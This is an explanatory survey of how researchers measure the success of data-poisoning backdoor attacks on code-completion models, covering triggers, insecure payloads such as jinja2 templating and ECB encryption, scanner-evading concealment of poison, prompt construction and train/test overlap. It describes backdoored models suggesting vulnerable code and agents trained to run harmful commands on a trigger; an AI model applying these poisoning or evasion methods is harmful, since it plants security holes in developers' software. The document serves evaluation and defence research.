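# Measuring attack success for code models on held-out prompts cut from real repositories

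## What does a poisoned code model do, and what does a success rate try to measure?

A code-completion model is a language model that continues the code a programmer has written so far. The code editor shows the continuation as a suggestion, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. These models learn largely from public code on sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish a project. An attacker can therefore *poison* the training data by adding files crafted to make the trained model misbehave in situations the attacker chooses. In the attacks considered here, the model suggests a call with a known security hole where a careful programmer would have written a safe one. To measure how well such an attack works, researchers take real source files, cut each one off just before the safe call, and have the model continue the code. The attack success rate is the share of completions that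 contain the insecure call.

### How a model completes code

The *prompt* is the text given to the model. For code completion, it is usually the code above the cursor. A tokenizer splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, while a rarer word is split into several. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the completion is long enough.

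Always picking the most probable token would give the same completion every time. Most of the experiments use *sampling* instead, which means drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token i the raw score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

so a low temperature concentrates the draw on the favourite and a high one spreads it out. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, recorded what an unpoisoned model predicted at a line of a real program where the developer had to choose an encryption mode. It gave 91.7% to CBC, a standard mode, and 3.8% to ECB, an insecure one. If each mode were a single token, CBC would lead ECB by about 24 to 1 at temperature 1, by about 200 to 1 at 0.6, and by about 8 million to 1 at 0.2. The same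 model can therefore look harmless or slightly risky depending on a setting that has nothing to do with its training.

The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Many of these experiments attack CodeGen, a family of open models from the software company Salesforce, using a window of 2,048 tokens. In a long file, a licence notice at the top can fall outside that window, and then it has no effect on the suggestion. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger had to work around this problem in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) because their attack depends on such a notice.

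Training usually happens in two stages. Pre-training on an enormous body of text and code is expensive, so most people start from a model that somebody else has pre-trained and train it further on a smaller collection suited to their purpose. Most of the experiments introduce the poison during this second stage, called *fine-tuning*. The poisoned share of the data can be small. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CodeGen model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160, or 0.2%, were poisoned.

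### What the attacker wants the model to write

The *payload* is the specific insecure code that the attacker wants the model to suggest. (Some papers call it the bait.) The *secure counterpart* is the safe call that the original programmer wrote in the same place. One pair recurs throughout this research. It comes from Flask, a Python library for building websites, and a small example shows what is at stake:

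```python
@app.route("/hello")
def hello():
    name = request.args.get("name")
    return
```

The developer now needs to fill the visitor's name into a page template. The secure version calls `render_template()`, which, with an ordinary HTML template, converts special characters in the name so that a browser displays them as plain text. The payload is `jinja2.Template().render()`, which uses the same template engine directly and leaves that protection off by default. Both versions produce the same page for a visitor called Anna, but if a visitor submits a piece of JavaScript as a name, the payload places a working script in the page, which can then steal cookies, for example. This weakness is cross-site scripting, number 79 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of software weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

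Aghakhani and colleagues made this pair one of their four test cases, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) still uses it to test a method for finding poisoned models. The other common pairs also consist of a safe call and a plausible unsafe alternative.

| Secure counterpart | Payload | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| `render_template()` | `jinja2.Template().render()` | Cross-site scripting (CWE-79): a visitor's input can run as a script in the page |
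| `send_from_directory()` | `send_file()` | Path traversal (CWE-22): a visitor can request files outside the intended folder |
| `yaml.safe_load()` | `yaml.load()` with an unsafe loader | Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502): a crafted data file can execute code |
| CBC encryption mode | ECB encryption mode | Risky cryptography (CWE-327): identical blocks of plain text give identical encrypted blocks |

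A poisoned model is meant to write the payload only for certain prompts, and the *trigger* is the feature of a prompt that is meant to bring it out. Schuster and colleagues stress that the attacker cannot edit the victim's code, so the trigger has to be something that developers write anyway. A contextual trigger is a coding situation, such as any Flask function that is about to render a template. A textual trigger is a particular piece of text, such as a company's copyright line, which limits the attack to people whose files contain it. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses a still subtler trigger, the layout that an automatic code formatter gives to a file. With a textual trigger, researchers can test the same cut file twice, without the trigger (a *clean prompt*) and with it (a *triggered prompt*). Some attacks have no trigger, including the one that *Detecting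 Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) examines.

The model should behave as before outside the targeted situation, and in the early experiments it did. When Schuster and colleagues poisoned the training data of a GPT-2-based model, the share of test files in which ECB was its top suggestion for encryption mode rose from 0% to 100%. Its general accuracy, measured as how often the developer's actual choice was among its top five suggestions, stayed close to its earlier 92.7%.

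### The attacks that the rates compare

Five attacks supply most of the measurements, and they differ in how the payload appears in the poisoned files. SIMPLE, Aghakhani and colleagues' name for the approach of Schuster and colleagues, leaves the payload in plain view as ordinary code. COVERT places it in comments or docstrings, the explanatory text inside a program, which security scanners generally skip. TrojanPuzzle also uses docstrings but always leaves out one part of the payload, which the model has to take from the victim's prompt. CodeBreaker, from *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), puts the payload in ordinary code but disguises it so that scanners fail to recognise it, without changing what it does. Like TrojanPuzzle, the directional-map attack of Rubel and colleagues leaves out part of the payload, but the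 model can derive the missing part from a word in the prompt that need not resemble it.

Attacks that better conceal their payload tend to be less effective. Across four weaknesses and three rounds of fine-tuning, Aghakhani and colleagues obtained at least one insecure suggestion in ten for 41.9% of prompts with SIMPLE, 41.3% with COVERT and 20.4% with TrojanPuzzle. COVERT's hiding of the payload in docstrings barely lowered the rate, while TrojanPuzzle's withholding of part of the payload roughly halved it. The lower rate does not make TrojanPuzzle the lesser threat, because a defender who searches the training files for the complete payload would remove the other two attacks' poison but miss TrojanPuzzle's.

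### The quantity behind the rate

Percentages like these estimate the chance that a developer who writes new code in the targeted situation is shown the payload. If p(x) is the probability that one completion of the unfinished code x contains the payload, this chance is the average of p(x) over all the code x that developers will write in that situation. Nobody can observe this average, so researchers replace the future code with a few dozen or a few hundred existing files, and each p(x) with a handful of sampled completions. They then report either the share of all completions that contain the payload or *attack@k*, the share of prompts for which at least one of k completions does.

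The definition has two limits. First, it covers only whether the suggestion appears on the screen, not whether the developer accepts it or whether a reviewer or scanner catches it later. Aghakhani and colleagues assume a victim who does little checking. Second, it covers only the targeted situation, which may be rare. In one experiment by Rubel and colleagues, 64% of completions contained the insecure `send_file` call when the trigger was present. The trigger was a licence line that appears in 0.13% of the files in their training data. The attack is severe for people who work on those files, but most other developers would never encounter it.

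Because the quantity concerns code that has not been written yet, the test prompts have to come from outside the poison data. Language models are known to memorise rare passages of their training text. If a test prompt came from a file also used to make poison samples, the model would have seen nearly the same lines during training, perhaps many times, followed by the payload. It might then reproduce the payload from memory without having learned to connect it with the situation. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore reserved 40 files per weakness for testing, and Rubel and colleagues excluded from testing every file they had used for poisoning. A test prompt drawn from outside the poison data is called a *held-out prompt*.

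An attack can succeed much more often on tasks like those in its training data than on tasks from elsewhere. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which run commands as well as write code, and trained models to issue a harmful command whenever a trigger appeared in the material they were reading. It tested the attack on held-out tasks from the same collection as the training data and on five open-source repositories from elsewhere. When the number of poisoned examples was 25% of the number of clean ones, the attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of trials on the held-out tasks, but in only 33% to 63% on the repositories. At 10% and below, it sometimes worked on the held-out tasks but never on the repositories. These doses are far larger than the 0.2% used by Aghakhani and colleagues, and a command is a different output from a line of code, so the size of the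 gap may not carry over to completion models. Still, the held-out tasks gave far too favourable a picture of the attack, which shows that keeping the exact poison files out of the test is necessary but not enough.

### Two things the rate leaves out

Researchers measure a model's programming ability separately from the success rate, because nobody would keep using a model that poisoning had visibly damaged. One common measure is *perplexity*, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary code it has not seen. A perplexity of 3 means that its predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. Another is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests that a correct solution must pass.

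Neither perplexity nor HumanEval score can substitute for the success rate. Rubel and colleagues used the directional-map attack to poison two copies of the same small CodeGen model, one with the `send_file` payload and one with the `jinja2` payload. Both copies had a perplexity of 3.52, the same as a copy fine-tuned on clean data, and their first attempts solved 5.2% and 5.3% of the HumanEval problems, against 5.5% for the clean copy. But on triggered prompts, the `send_file` copy wrote its payload in 64% of completions and the `jinja2` copy in 1%. A larger drop in HumanEval score does not necessarily mean a higher success rate either. Tran and colleagues implanted five weaknesses in a far stronger model with 32 billion parameters. SQL injection lowered its HumanEval score the most, from 85.4% to 73.8%, but was the weakness the model reproduced least reliably.

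The success rate also does not measure how insecure code models are in general. Models write vulnerable code even without an attacker, because they learned from programmers who do the same. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) treats this as a separate line of research with its own benchmarks, such as SecurityEval and CodeLMSec, which give models neutral requests and count the weaknesses in the code they write. The two subjects overlap in the *base rate*, which is how often an unpoisoned model writes the payload on the same prompts. The base rate varies a great deal between payloads. In the 18,310 repositories that Aghakhani and colleagues collected, the `jinja2` payload occurred seven times and the `send_file` payload 504 times. Before any poisoning, their model never wrote the `jinja2` payload on the test prompts, but it wrote the `send_file` payload at least once in ten attempts for 12.5% of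 the relevant prompts.

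## How do researchers cut test prompts from real repositories?

To build a set of test prompts, researchers need a large collection of code, a way to find the files that contain the safe call, and a rule for where to cut. Aghakhani and colleagues described a procedure that covers all three. Yan and colleagues copied most of it to test CodeBreaker, and Rubel and colleagues changed it in several places. Schuster and colleagues built the prompts for their older large study quite differently.

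### From 18,310 repositories to 40 files

Aghakhani and colleagues began with 18,310 public GitHub repositories written mainly in Python. They first removed duplicate files, because programmers copy popular files between projects and a test file with a copy in the training data would not be new to the model. This left 614,901 files, about 5.9 GiB of code.

They then divided the collection by repository into parts of 40%, 40% and 20%, so all the files of one project fall into the same part. The first part supplies both the test prompts and the raw material for the poison samples. The second supplies clean files for fine-tuning. The researchers drew 10,000 files from the third to measure perplexity.

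Yan and colleagues used the same proportions on a larger collection. They took the 1,000 most-starred Python repositories for each quarter from 2017 to 2022, about 24,000 in all, and kept 1,080,606 files after cleaning. They split these into parts of 432,242, 432,243 and 216,121 files, or 40%, 40% and 20% to the nearest file. They probably divided individual files, because repositories vary so much in size that splitting by repository would be unlikely to give such exact proportions. If so, files from one repository can end up in different parts.

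Researchers next find the *relevant files*, those that contain the secure counterpart. They use only these files because, as Rubel and colleagues point out, a Flask payload would make little sense in a file that does not use Flask. Aghakhani and colleagues used text patterns to search the first part of their collection for Python functions that contain the safe call. The first version of their paper reports 1,347 relevant files for `render_template()`, 863 for `yaml.safe_load()` and 88 for `send_from_directory()`. The 40 files reserved for testing `send_from_directory()` were nearly half of those 88.

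These counts depend heavily on the collection and perhaps on the exact search pattern. Yan and colleagues' first part was much larger, but only 535 of its files contained `render_template()`. That is about one file in 800, compared with roughly one in 180 for Aghakhani and colleagues.

A pattern search can also return files that are already insecure. Another of Yan and colleagues' test cases uses `requests.get()`, which fetches a web page and by default checks that the server is genuine. The payload is the same call with an extra argument that turns the check off. Their search for `requests.get()` returned 4,019 files in the first part, and 427 of them already contained that argument. Such a file can supply a proper test prompt only if it also contains a safe call, and searching for the function name alone does not separate safe calls from insecure ones.

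Using only real code limits which weaknesses researchers can test. Reviewers asked Aghakhani and colleagues for an example of CWE-20, improper input validation. They replied that they could not find real code in which the situation arose. They chose not to use a textbook example from the documentation of CodeQL, a tool that scans code for weaknesses, because they wanted every test prompt to come from a real repository.

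### Where the file ends

For each of the 40 files, Aghakhani and colleagues located the safe call and deleted it, along with everything after it. What is left is the prompt. In pseudocode, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
files = remove_duplicates(python_files(repositories))
part1, part2, part3 = split_by_repository(files, 40%, 40%, 20%)

relevant   = files in part1 with SAFE_CALL inside a function
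test_files = 40 files from relevant        # kept out of the poison

for file in test_files:
    cut    = position where SAFE_CALL begins
    prompt = file[start : cut]
    for temperature in 0.2, 0.6, 1.0:
        sample 50 completions of prompt
```

An invented file, `recipes.py`, shows what the procedure does. It belongs to a small website for sharing recipes.

```python
 1  # Recipe Box, a website for sharing recipes
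 2  from flask import Flask, render_template, request
 3  import storage
 4
 5  app = Flask(__name__)
 6
 7  @app.route("/")
 8  def index():
 9      recipes = storage.latest(10)
10      return render_template("index.html", recipes=recipes)
11
12  @app.route("/search")
13  def search():
14      """Show the recipes that match the visitor's query."""
15      query = request.args.get("q", "")
16      results = storage.find(query)
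17      return render_template("search.html", query=query, results=results)
18
19  if __name__ == "__main__":
20      app.run()
```

The safe call to `render_template` occurs on lines 10 and 17, but the name first appears on line 2, where the file imports it. A search for the bare name would stop there and produce the useless prompt `from flask import Flask,`. Searching for the name followed by an opening parenthesis avoids this.

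Suppose the cut falls at the second call. The prompt then consists of lines 1 to 16 and the first word of line 17, so it ends like this:

```python
@app.route("/search")
def search():
    """Show the recipes that match the visitor's query."""
    query = request.args.get("q", "")
    results = storage.find(query)
    return
```

The model has to continue from `return`. If it writes `render_template(`, it has matched the original programmer's choice. If it writes `jinja2.Template(` and then renders the page with it, it has produced the payload. Lines 18 to 20 are removed, although they have nothing to do with the choice, because the model is supposed to see only the code above the cursor.

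Cutting at the first call gives a shorter prompt, which consists of lines 1 to 9 and the word `return`. The longer prompt still contains the safe call on line 10, which the model can imitate. Aghakhani and colleagues refer to "the secure relevant code" as though each file contained one such call, so their description does not settle which of the two to cut. They announced that they would release the source code of all their experiments in a Microsoft repository called CodeGenerationPoisoning, which should show which call they cut.

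In one of their case studies, Schuster and colleagues used a program that chooses an encryption mode twice, once to encrypt and again to decrypt. They scored only the first choice, because the model generally suggests whatever mode the user chose earlier in the file.

### Drawing the completions

Researchers run each prompt through the model many times. In the revised version of their paper, Aghakhani and colleagues drew 50 completions at each of three temperatures. With 40 prompts, that is 2,000 completions per temperature and 6,000 in total for each weakness and each poisoned model. The first version used ten completions per temperature. Yan and colleagues also used ten in their main experiments, and Rubel and colleagues drew ten at a single temperature of 0.6.

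All of them also used a filter called *top-p sampling*, with p set to 0.95. At each step, the software ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps only as many from the top as it needs to reach a total of 95%, and draws from those. The filter can make an unlikely payload impossible. In the earlier encryption example, CBC had 91.7% and ECB had 3.8%. If each mode is again treated as one token, CBC alone falls short of 95% at temperature 1, so ECB can still be drawn. At temperature 0.6, CBC rises to about 99%, so ECB is never drawn, however many completions are sampled.

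A short limit on completion length can also lower the measured success rate of long payloads. Yan and colleagues and Rubel and colleagues both stopped completions at 128 tokens, while Aghakhani and colleagues state no limit. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the most heavily disguised payload was also the longest, and many completions broke off before its end. The success rate rose when they doubled the limit to 256 tokens, so part of the difference in success between their payloads comes from the token limit rather than from what the model learned.

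### Prompts with and without an added trigger

The first version of TrojanPuzzle used a textual trigger, so Aghakhani and colleagues made a clean and a triggered prompt from every test file. They added the trigger text at the beginning of the function that they had cut. Yan and colleagues did the same. With the comment that they used for cross-site scripting, the end of the triggered prompt from `recipes.py` would be:

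```python
@app.route("/search")
def search():
    # Process the proper template by calling the secure method
    """Show the recipes that match the visitor's query."""
    query = request.args.get("q", "")
    results = storage.find(query)
    return
```

Because the clean and triggered prompts differ in a single line, any systematic difference between their completions must come from that line.

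Aghakhani and colleagues argued that the trigger's position does not matter as long as it lies within the context window, because a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, can take every token in the window into account. This shows that the model can use a trigger anywhere in the prompt, but only an experiment can determine whether it uses a distant trigger as readily as a near one.

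Clean prompts sometimes contain the trigger. Yan and colleagues also tried the line `from flask import render_template` as a trigger. Files that call `render_template()` normally import it first, as `recipes.py` does on line 2, so the clean prompt already contains the trigger or something very close to it. After one round of fine-tuning, the model poisoned with the version of CodeBreaker designed to get past conventional scanners wrote the payload at least once for 16 of the 40 clean prompts, compared with 1 of 40 when the comment was the trigger.

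When Yan and colleagues used another trigger, `import freq`, which real files hardly ever contain, the figure was 13 of 40. This suggests that the import line that was there from the start was not the cause. They suspect that a model has trouble treating a line as special when it looks like ordinary code.

Rubel and colleagues face a milder form of the problem in an experiment that uses the Apache License, a common open-source licence, as its trigger. The licence appears in 8.24% of the files in their collection, so about ten of 120 randomly chosen files would contain it before anyone added it.

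### The change of trigger in January 2024

In a real attack, someone has to write the trigger. This is especially difficult for TrojanPuzzle, which needs the missing part of its payload, such as `render`, to be in the victim's prompt. In the first version of their paper, Aghakhani and colleagues put this word in the added comment and assumed that the attacker could somehow get it into the victim's file. Rubel and colleagues object that this assumes the attacker has write access to the victim's prompt.

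The revised version, which appeared on 24 January 2024, omits the added text in its main experiments, so the test prompt is the cut file alone. According to Yan and colleagues, the attack now relies on a contextual trigger. The missing word has to come from the file, and Rubel and colleagues report that the word now comes from the import lines in TrojanPuzzle. In `recipes.py`, line 2 would supply it, since `render_template` contains `render`.

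The change reverses how the same completion is scored. Suppose a poisoned model continues the cut `recipes.py`, with nothing added, by writing the `jinja2` payload. Under the 2023 rules, this was an attack error because the prompt contained no trigger. Under the 2024 rules, it is a success because what used to be the clean prompt is now the test prompt.

As a result, researchers can't compare the model's output on each prompt with its output on a clean version, because removing the trigger from the file would also remove the situation in which the choice arises. Instead, they have to compare the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one on the same prompts.

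Success rates from before and after the change should not be ranked together. Yan and colleagues tested three versions of CodeBreaker, which differ in how thoroughly they disguise the payload, under both sets of rules. With the added comment, models attacked with the three versions produced the payload at least once in ten attempts for 55%, 52% and 48% of the prompts, averaged over three rounds of fine-tuning. With the contextual trigger, the averages were 39%, 38% and 41%, even though the models had 50 attempts at each prompt.

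In Aghakhani and colleagues' test of path traversal, the rates rose instead. The first version of the paper reports at least one insecure completion for 40% of the prompts with SIMPLE, 30% with COVERT and 27.5% with TrojanPuzzle. In the revised version, the best rates within ten attempts were 80%, 80% and 55%. Both tests used the same small CodeGen model, with 0.2% of the files poisoned. But the revision also changed the make-up of the poison files, and Yan and colleagues adopted that change, so neither the fall nor the rise can be attributed to the trigger alone.

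In one later experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues still added text to the prompts. To imitate an attack on a particular developer, they inserted an author line with that developer's e-mail address into the same path-traversal prompts. After one round of fine-tuning, the three attacks produced the payload within 50 attempts for 80.8% of the prompts on average. Without the author line, the rates were between 77.5% and 80%.

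### Removing the whole line, or only the arguments

Rubel and colleagues took their files from CodeParrot, a public collection of about 54 GB of Python code from GitHub. They also split it by repository, but in very different proportions: about 3 GB for fine-tuning, 1 GB for checking the model's general ability, and the remaining 50 GB as a reserve for poison samples and test prompts. The large reserve let them test most weaknesses on 120 files, but they found only 91 for CWE-916, in which a program hashes passwords with too few rounds of computation.

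Their usual cut removes the whole line that contains the safe call. In `recipes.py`, the longer prompt would end with line 16, and the model would have to write `return` itself, perhaps after other code, such as a line that sorts the results. This cut suits their cross-site scripting payload, which opens the template file in a `with` statement. Python does not allow `with` directly after `return`, so a prompt that ended in `return` would rule out that form of the payload.

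For two weaknesses, they left more of the line standing. Consider a line that sets up AES, a standard encryption algorithm:

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
```

In the AES test, the prompt ends with `cipher = AES.new(`, just after the opening parenthesis, so the model only has to fill in the arguments, including the mode. For CWE-916, the prompt ends with `hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac(`, and the payload is a low number of rounds. A successful attack in these two tests means that the model chose insecure arguments after the programmer had already decided to encrypt or hash something. In the other tests, the model also has to write the call itself.

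Rubel and colleagues kept the pairing of clean and triggered prompts. They inserted triggers such as licence notices at a random place in the 150 lines before the cut, so that the triggers stayed within the context window. The place had to be outside any function, preferably at the outermost level of the file. In `recipes.py`, the notice could go on the blank line 6 or line 11. They concede that some of these positions are not fully realistic. One evaluation uses 120 clean and 120 triggered prompts with ten completions each, for a total of 2,400 completions.

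### Inserting the choice into a file that never had it

Few natural test files are available when the choice is rare. Schuster and colleagues split 3,400 popular repositories into 2,800 for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. Only 2% of the training repositories contained code that selects an AES encryption mode. In case studies of three real projects, they tested natural files at the places where the programmers had made their choices. For comparison, they found only four files from other projects in the test set that set an encryption mode and four that set a version of SSL, the protocol for secure connections.

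For their large study, the researchers created the choices themselves. They drew 1,500 random files from the test repositories and inserted a security-relevant line from another test file at a random place in each. They discarded any file that no longer parsed as Python. Applied to `recipes.py`, the method might place the AES line above in the middle of `index()`, where nothing else involves encryption.

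They also gave the model much less freedom. The question put to it was only which attribute should follow `AES.`, and a conventional code analyser supplied the list of permissible answers: the attributes of the AES module that occurred in the training code. The researchers then rescaled the model's probabilities so that those on the list added up to 1. If pᵢ is the model's original probability for attribute i and A is the list, the rescaled probability is

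qᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈A pⱼ

Suppose the model gives 30% to `MODE_CBC`, 2% to `MODE_ECB` and 68% to text that is not on the list. After rescaling, CBC has 93.75% and ECB has 6.25%. A model that wrote freely would produce ECB 2% of the time, so rescaling roughly triples the figure. This is appropriate for an editor that shows the programmer a menu of valid attributes, which is what Schuster and colleagues wanted to simulate, but not for an assistant that writes whole lines.

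For the number of hashing rounds, the list contained every number in the model's vocabulary. The researchers did not sample completions in either case. They recorded how often the payload ranked first, how often it ranked in the top five, and its probability.

With so few natural choices to compare, it is hard to know how closely inserted ones resemble them. Before any poisoning, the GPT-2-based model gave the insecure protocol SSLv3 an average confidence of 21.4% on the inserted lines, but 12.4% on the four natural files from other projects. For encryption mode, an attack aimed at all files had the same result on both kinds of file, raising the model's confidence in ECB to 100% on the inserted lines and in the two case studies that involved encryption.

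Schuster and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at one repository. They inserted the choice into files that already contained the trigger, which was text that identifies the repository, such as an import of one of its own modules. Rubel and colleagues instead add the trigger to files that already contain the choice. In the main experiments of the revised TrojanPuzzle paper, the trigger and the choice both come from the original file. This makes its prompts the most realistic of the large tests, but it has only 40 per weakness.

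The prompt counts below are per weakness, except for Schuster and colleagues' 1,500, which is the number of files they started with for attacks aimed at all files.

| Study | Source of files | Number of prompts | Cut point | Trigger | Completions per prompt | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, large study | 300 test repositories from a 2020 GitHub archive | 1,500, minus files that did not parse | Just before the attribute or number | The inserted line; for attacks on one repository, also text typical of it | None sampled; ranked list of options | Does not apply |
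| Aghakhani and colleagues, first version | 18,310 GitHub repositories | 40 clean, 40 triggered | Start of the safe call | Text added at the start of the function | 10 at each of three temperatures | None stated |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, January 2024 | The same 18,310 repositories | 40 | Start of the safe call | The coding situation | 50 at each of three temperatures | None stated |
| Yan and colleagues, main experiments | About 24,000 GitHub repositories | 40 clean, 40 triggered | Start of the safe call | Comment or import line added at the start of the function | 10 at each of three temperatures | 128 tokens |
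| Rubel and colleagues | CodeParrot, 50 GB reserve | 120 clean, 120 triggered (91 of each for CWE-916) | Start of the line; after the opening parenthesis for CWE-916 and CWE-327 | Licence or copyright line added outside any function | 10 at temperature 0.6 | 128 tokens |

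## Which files become test prompts, and has the model really not seen them?

A test file can be "unseen" in three senses. Researchers may have kept it out of the poison samples, which is all that "held-out" has meant so far, or out of the clean files they use for fine-tuning. It may also be missing from the much larger body of code on which somebody else pre-trained the model. The studies generally control the poison and fine-tuning files, but most have no control over the pre-training data.

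Overlap between the test prompts and the training data can raise or lower the success rate, depending on which part of the training data contains it. Suppose another programmer has forked the invented recipe website (copied the whole project on GitHub) and changed little except its name. The fork contains the same `search()` function with the same safe call at the end. If the attacker makes poison samples from the fork's file, the model can repeat the payload from memory, and the success rate goes up. If the fork is among the clean fine-tuning files or in the pre-training data, the model is trained on the test prompt followed by `render_template("search.html", ...)`. A model that has memorised this line will write the safe call, and the success rate goes down.

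| Test | Kept out of the poison samples? | Kept out of the clean training files? | Kept out of pre-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, attacks on all files | Yes, by repository | Yes, by repository | Yes, the models learned code only from the training repositories |
| Schuster and colleagues, attacks on one repository | Partly: the poison contains text from the tested files, but not their security choice | Yes, by repository | Yes, as above |
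| Aghakhani and colleagues | Yes, by file | Yes, by repository | No |
| Rubel and colleagues | Yes, by file | Yes, by repository | No |

### Test files from the same project as the poison

Aghakhani and colleagues made their poison by altering *base files* from the same part of the collection as the test files. No file was used for both poisoning and testing, but the paper describes no rule against using different files from the same project for each.

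Their code's documentation describes no such rule either. In *CodeGenerationPoisoning*, Aghakhani explains that one folder holds all the relevant files for a weakness and that a single script takes both the base files and the test files from it. The example command asks for 20 base files and 48 test files, whereas the published experiments used 10 and 40. Files from one project often share imports, helper functions and style, so seeing one of them with the payload in place makes it somewhat easier for a model to produce the payload in the others.

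This could matter more when the pool of relevant files is small. If the researchers drew the base and test files at random from the 88 relevant files for path traversal, any other relevant file from the same project as a base file had a 40 in 87 chance (46%) of becoming a test file. On the same assumption, the chance was 3% for cross-site scripting, which had 1,345 relevant files in the revised paper, and 5% for unsafe deserialization, which had 862.

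The attacks succeeded far more often on path traversal than on cross-site scripting, which Aghakhani and colleagues attribute to the rarity of the `jinja2` payload in ordinary code. Overlap could also have produced this gap, but their explanation fits all three results better because the attacks also did well on unsafe deserialization, where overlap was nearly as unlikely as for cross-site scripting. Overlap may still have raised the path-traversal rate somewhat.

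Rubel and colleagues also drew base files and test files from one pool, the 50 GB reserve. They used 40 base files per weakness and made 210 copies of each to poison 2% of the training data, so a base file from the same project as a test file would have a lot of influence. The problem is worst for password hashing, where the 40 base files and 91 test files may have been the entire supply. If so, every relevant file went into one set or the other, and a project with several could have files in both.

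The paired prompts provide a partial check. In the password-hashing test, the small model wrote the payload in 68% of completions when the prompt included the copyright line that served as the trigger, and in practically none when it didn't. If the model were merely responding to projects from the poison, it should have written the payload on some of the clean prompts too. But the poisoned copies also contained the trigger, while one copy in seven kept the original code with its safe call, so the model could have learned to write the payload when a prompt combined a familiar project with the trigger. Testing only on projects that supplied no base file would rule this out.

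Rubel and colleagues point out that such strict separation is somewhat unrealistic. An attacker and a model developer may well download the same public repositories. The model would then learn from both the attacker's altered files and the originals, which still contain the safe call. An experiment that keeps the originals out of the training data may therefore make the attack look a little stronger than it would be in practice.

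### Learning the trigger from the files under test

Schuster and colleagues allowed a more direct overlap in their attacks on a single repository. The attacker has to find text that identifies the target. For example, most files in vj4, a code-competition platform, import a module called `vj4`. The researchers took such features from the target's files, put them into the poison, and then tested the attack on the same files. When the feature was a name, they copied whole lines containing it.

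This looks like testing on the training data. It also gives the attacker an advantage that no real attacker has, because the code to be completed does not exist yet at the time of poisoning. Schuster and colleagues reply that a real attacker would study an older version of the repository, whose features would very probably appear in new files too. A typical feature occurs in dozens of the repository's files and sometimes in all of them. The researchers also checked by hand a new file added to the target. The model suggested the payload there too, although the poison contained none of the new file's lines that mentioned the name.

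The defence is mostly convincing, because the overlap exposed the model to the trigger but not the answer. The attack can only work if the model knows the trigger. The researchers themselves inserted the line with the security choice into the test files.

The experiment does not show how many future files will contain the feature. Schuster and colleagues chose repositories with at least 30 files in which no more than three features covered at least 75% of the files, and in which those features occurred in fewer than 5% of files elsewhere. They then tested only files that contained a feature. The results therefore apply to projects that are easy to recognise. Researchers could test whether new files will contain the features by learning them from last year's version of a repository and trying the attack on files that programmers have added since.

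### Copies that survive a split by repository

A fork counts as a separate repository, so a split by repository can still draw test prompts from the original while leaving the fork in the training set.

Removing exact duplicates catches only some of these copies, as Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, showed. He examined ten collections whose creators had already taken steps to remove identical files. To find near-duplicates, he compared the names and literal values that two files contain. If A and B are the sets of these tokens, their similarity is

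J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of tokens the files share divided by the number that occur in either. He required a similarity of at least about 0.8, and of about 0.7 when repeated tokens also counted. Suppose `recipes.py` has 30 different tokens and the fork replaces two of them. The files then share 28 tokens out of 32, a similarity of 0.875, so they pass the stricter threshold, although a search for identical files would miss them.

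By this measure, between 4.7% and 68.7% of the entries in the ten collections were duplicates. In a large collection of Java code, a random split by file left 24.1% of the test files with a near-duplicate in the training set. A split by project reduced this to 8.9%. Python collections varied. In one with 126,000 files, a split by file was expected to leave only 8.0% of the test files with a near-duplicate in the training set.

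Allamanis also measured the effect on code completion. A small language model trained on JavaScript predicted the next token correctly 55.1% of the time when the test set included near-duplicates of training files, and 49.1% of the time when it did not. Its accuracy on variable and function names fell from 17.7% to 8.6% without the duplicates. The difference grew when he enlarged the model, apparently because a larger model can memorise more. Names are what matter in an attack test, where the model has to choose between functions such as `send_from_directory` and `send_file`.

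If the Java figures held for a set of 40 test prompts, three or four would have a near-duplicate in the training data after a split by project, and nine or ten after a split by file. Aghakhani and colleagues do not say how similar two files had to be before they removed one as a duplicate. Yan and colleagues probably split by file, so their test prompts may have more near-duplicates in the training data. Most of these copies would come from clean files, which contain the safe call, so they would tend to lower the success rate. With 40 prompts, attack@k falls by 2.5 percentage points for each prompt on which the model switches from the payload to the safe call.

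Copies of the poison's base files work in the opposite direction but should be much rarer, because there are only a few dozen base files at most. A rough calculation shows what they could do. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of truly new prompts and on 90% of prompts that closely resemble a base file. If one test file in ten is of the latter kind, the measured rate is

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45%

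Allamanis argues that test sets for code completion should contain no duplicates, because programmers paste copied code rather than typing it with a completion model's help. The argument also applies to attack tests, because a developer who copies `search()` from another project never uses the model to complete its `return` statement.

### What the model saw before the experiment began

Even a perfect split controls only the files that the researchers put into training. Aghakhani and colleagues and Rubel and colleagues both began with the Multi version of CodeGen. Its makers had already trained it on The Pile, a large text collection that includes code from GitHub, and then on code in six languages, including Python, from Google's BigQuery data service. Rubel and colleagues took their test files from CodeParrot, whose creators also obtained their code from GitHub through BigQuery. The model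 had quite likely already seen some of these test files, including the safe call.

Aghakhani and colleagues did not start from CodeGen's Mono version, which received further training on Python files collected from GitHub in October 2021. Using Mono would have increased the risk that the model had already been trained on the test files.

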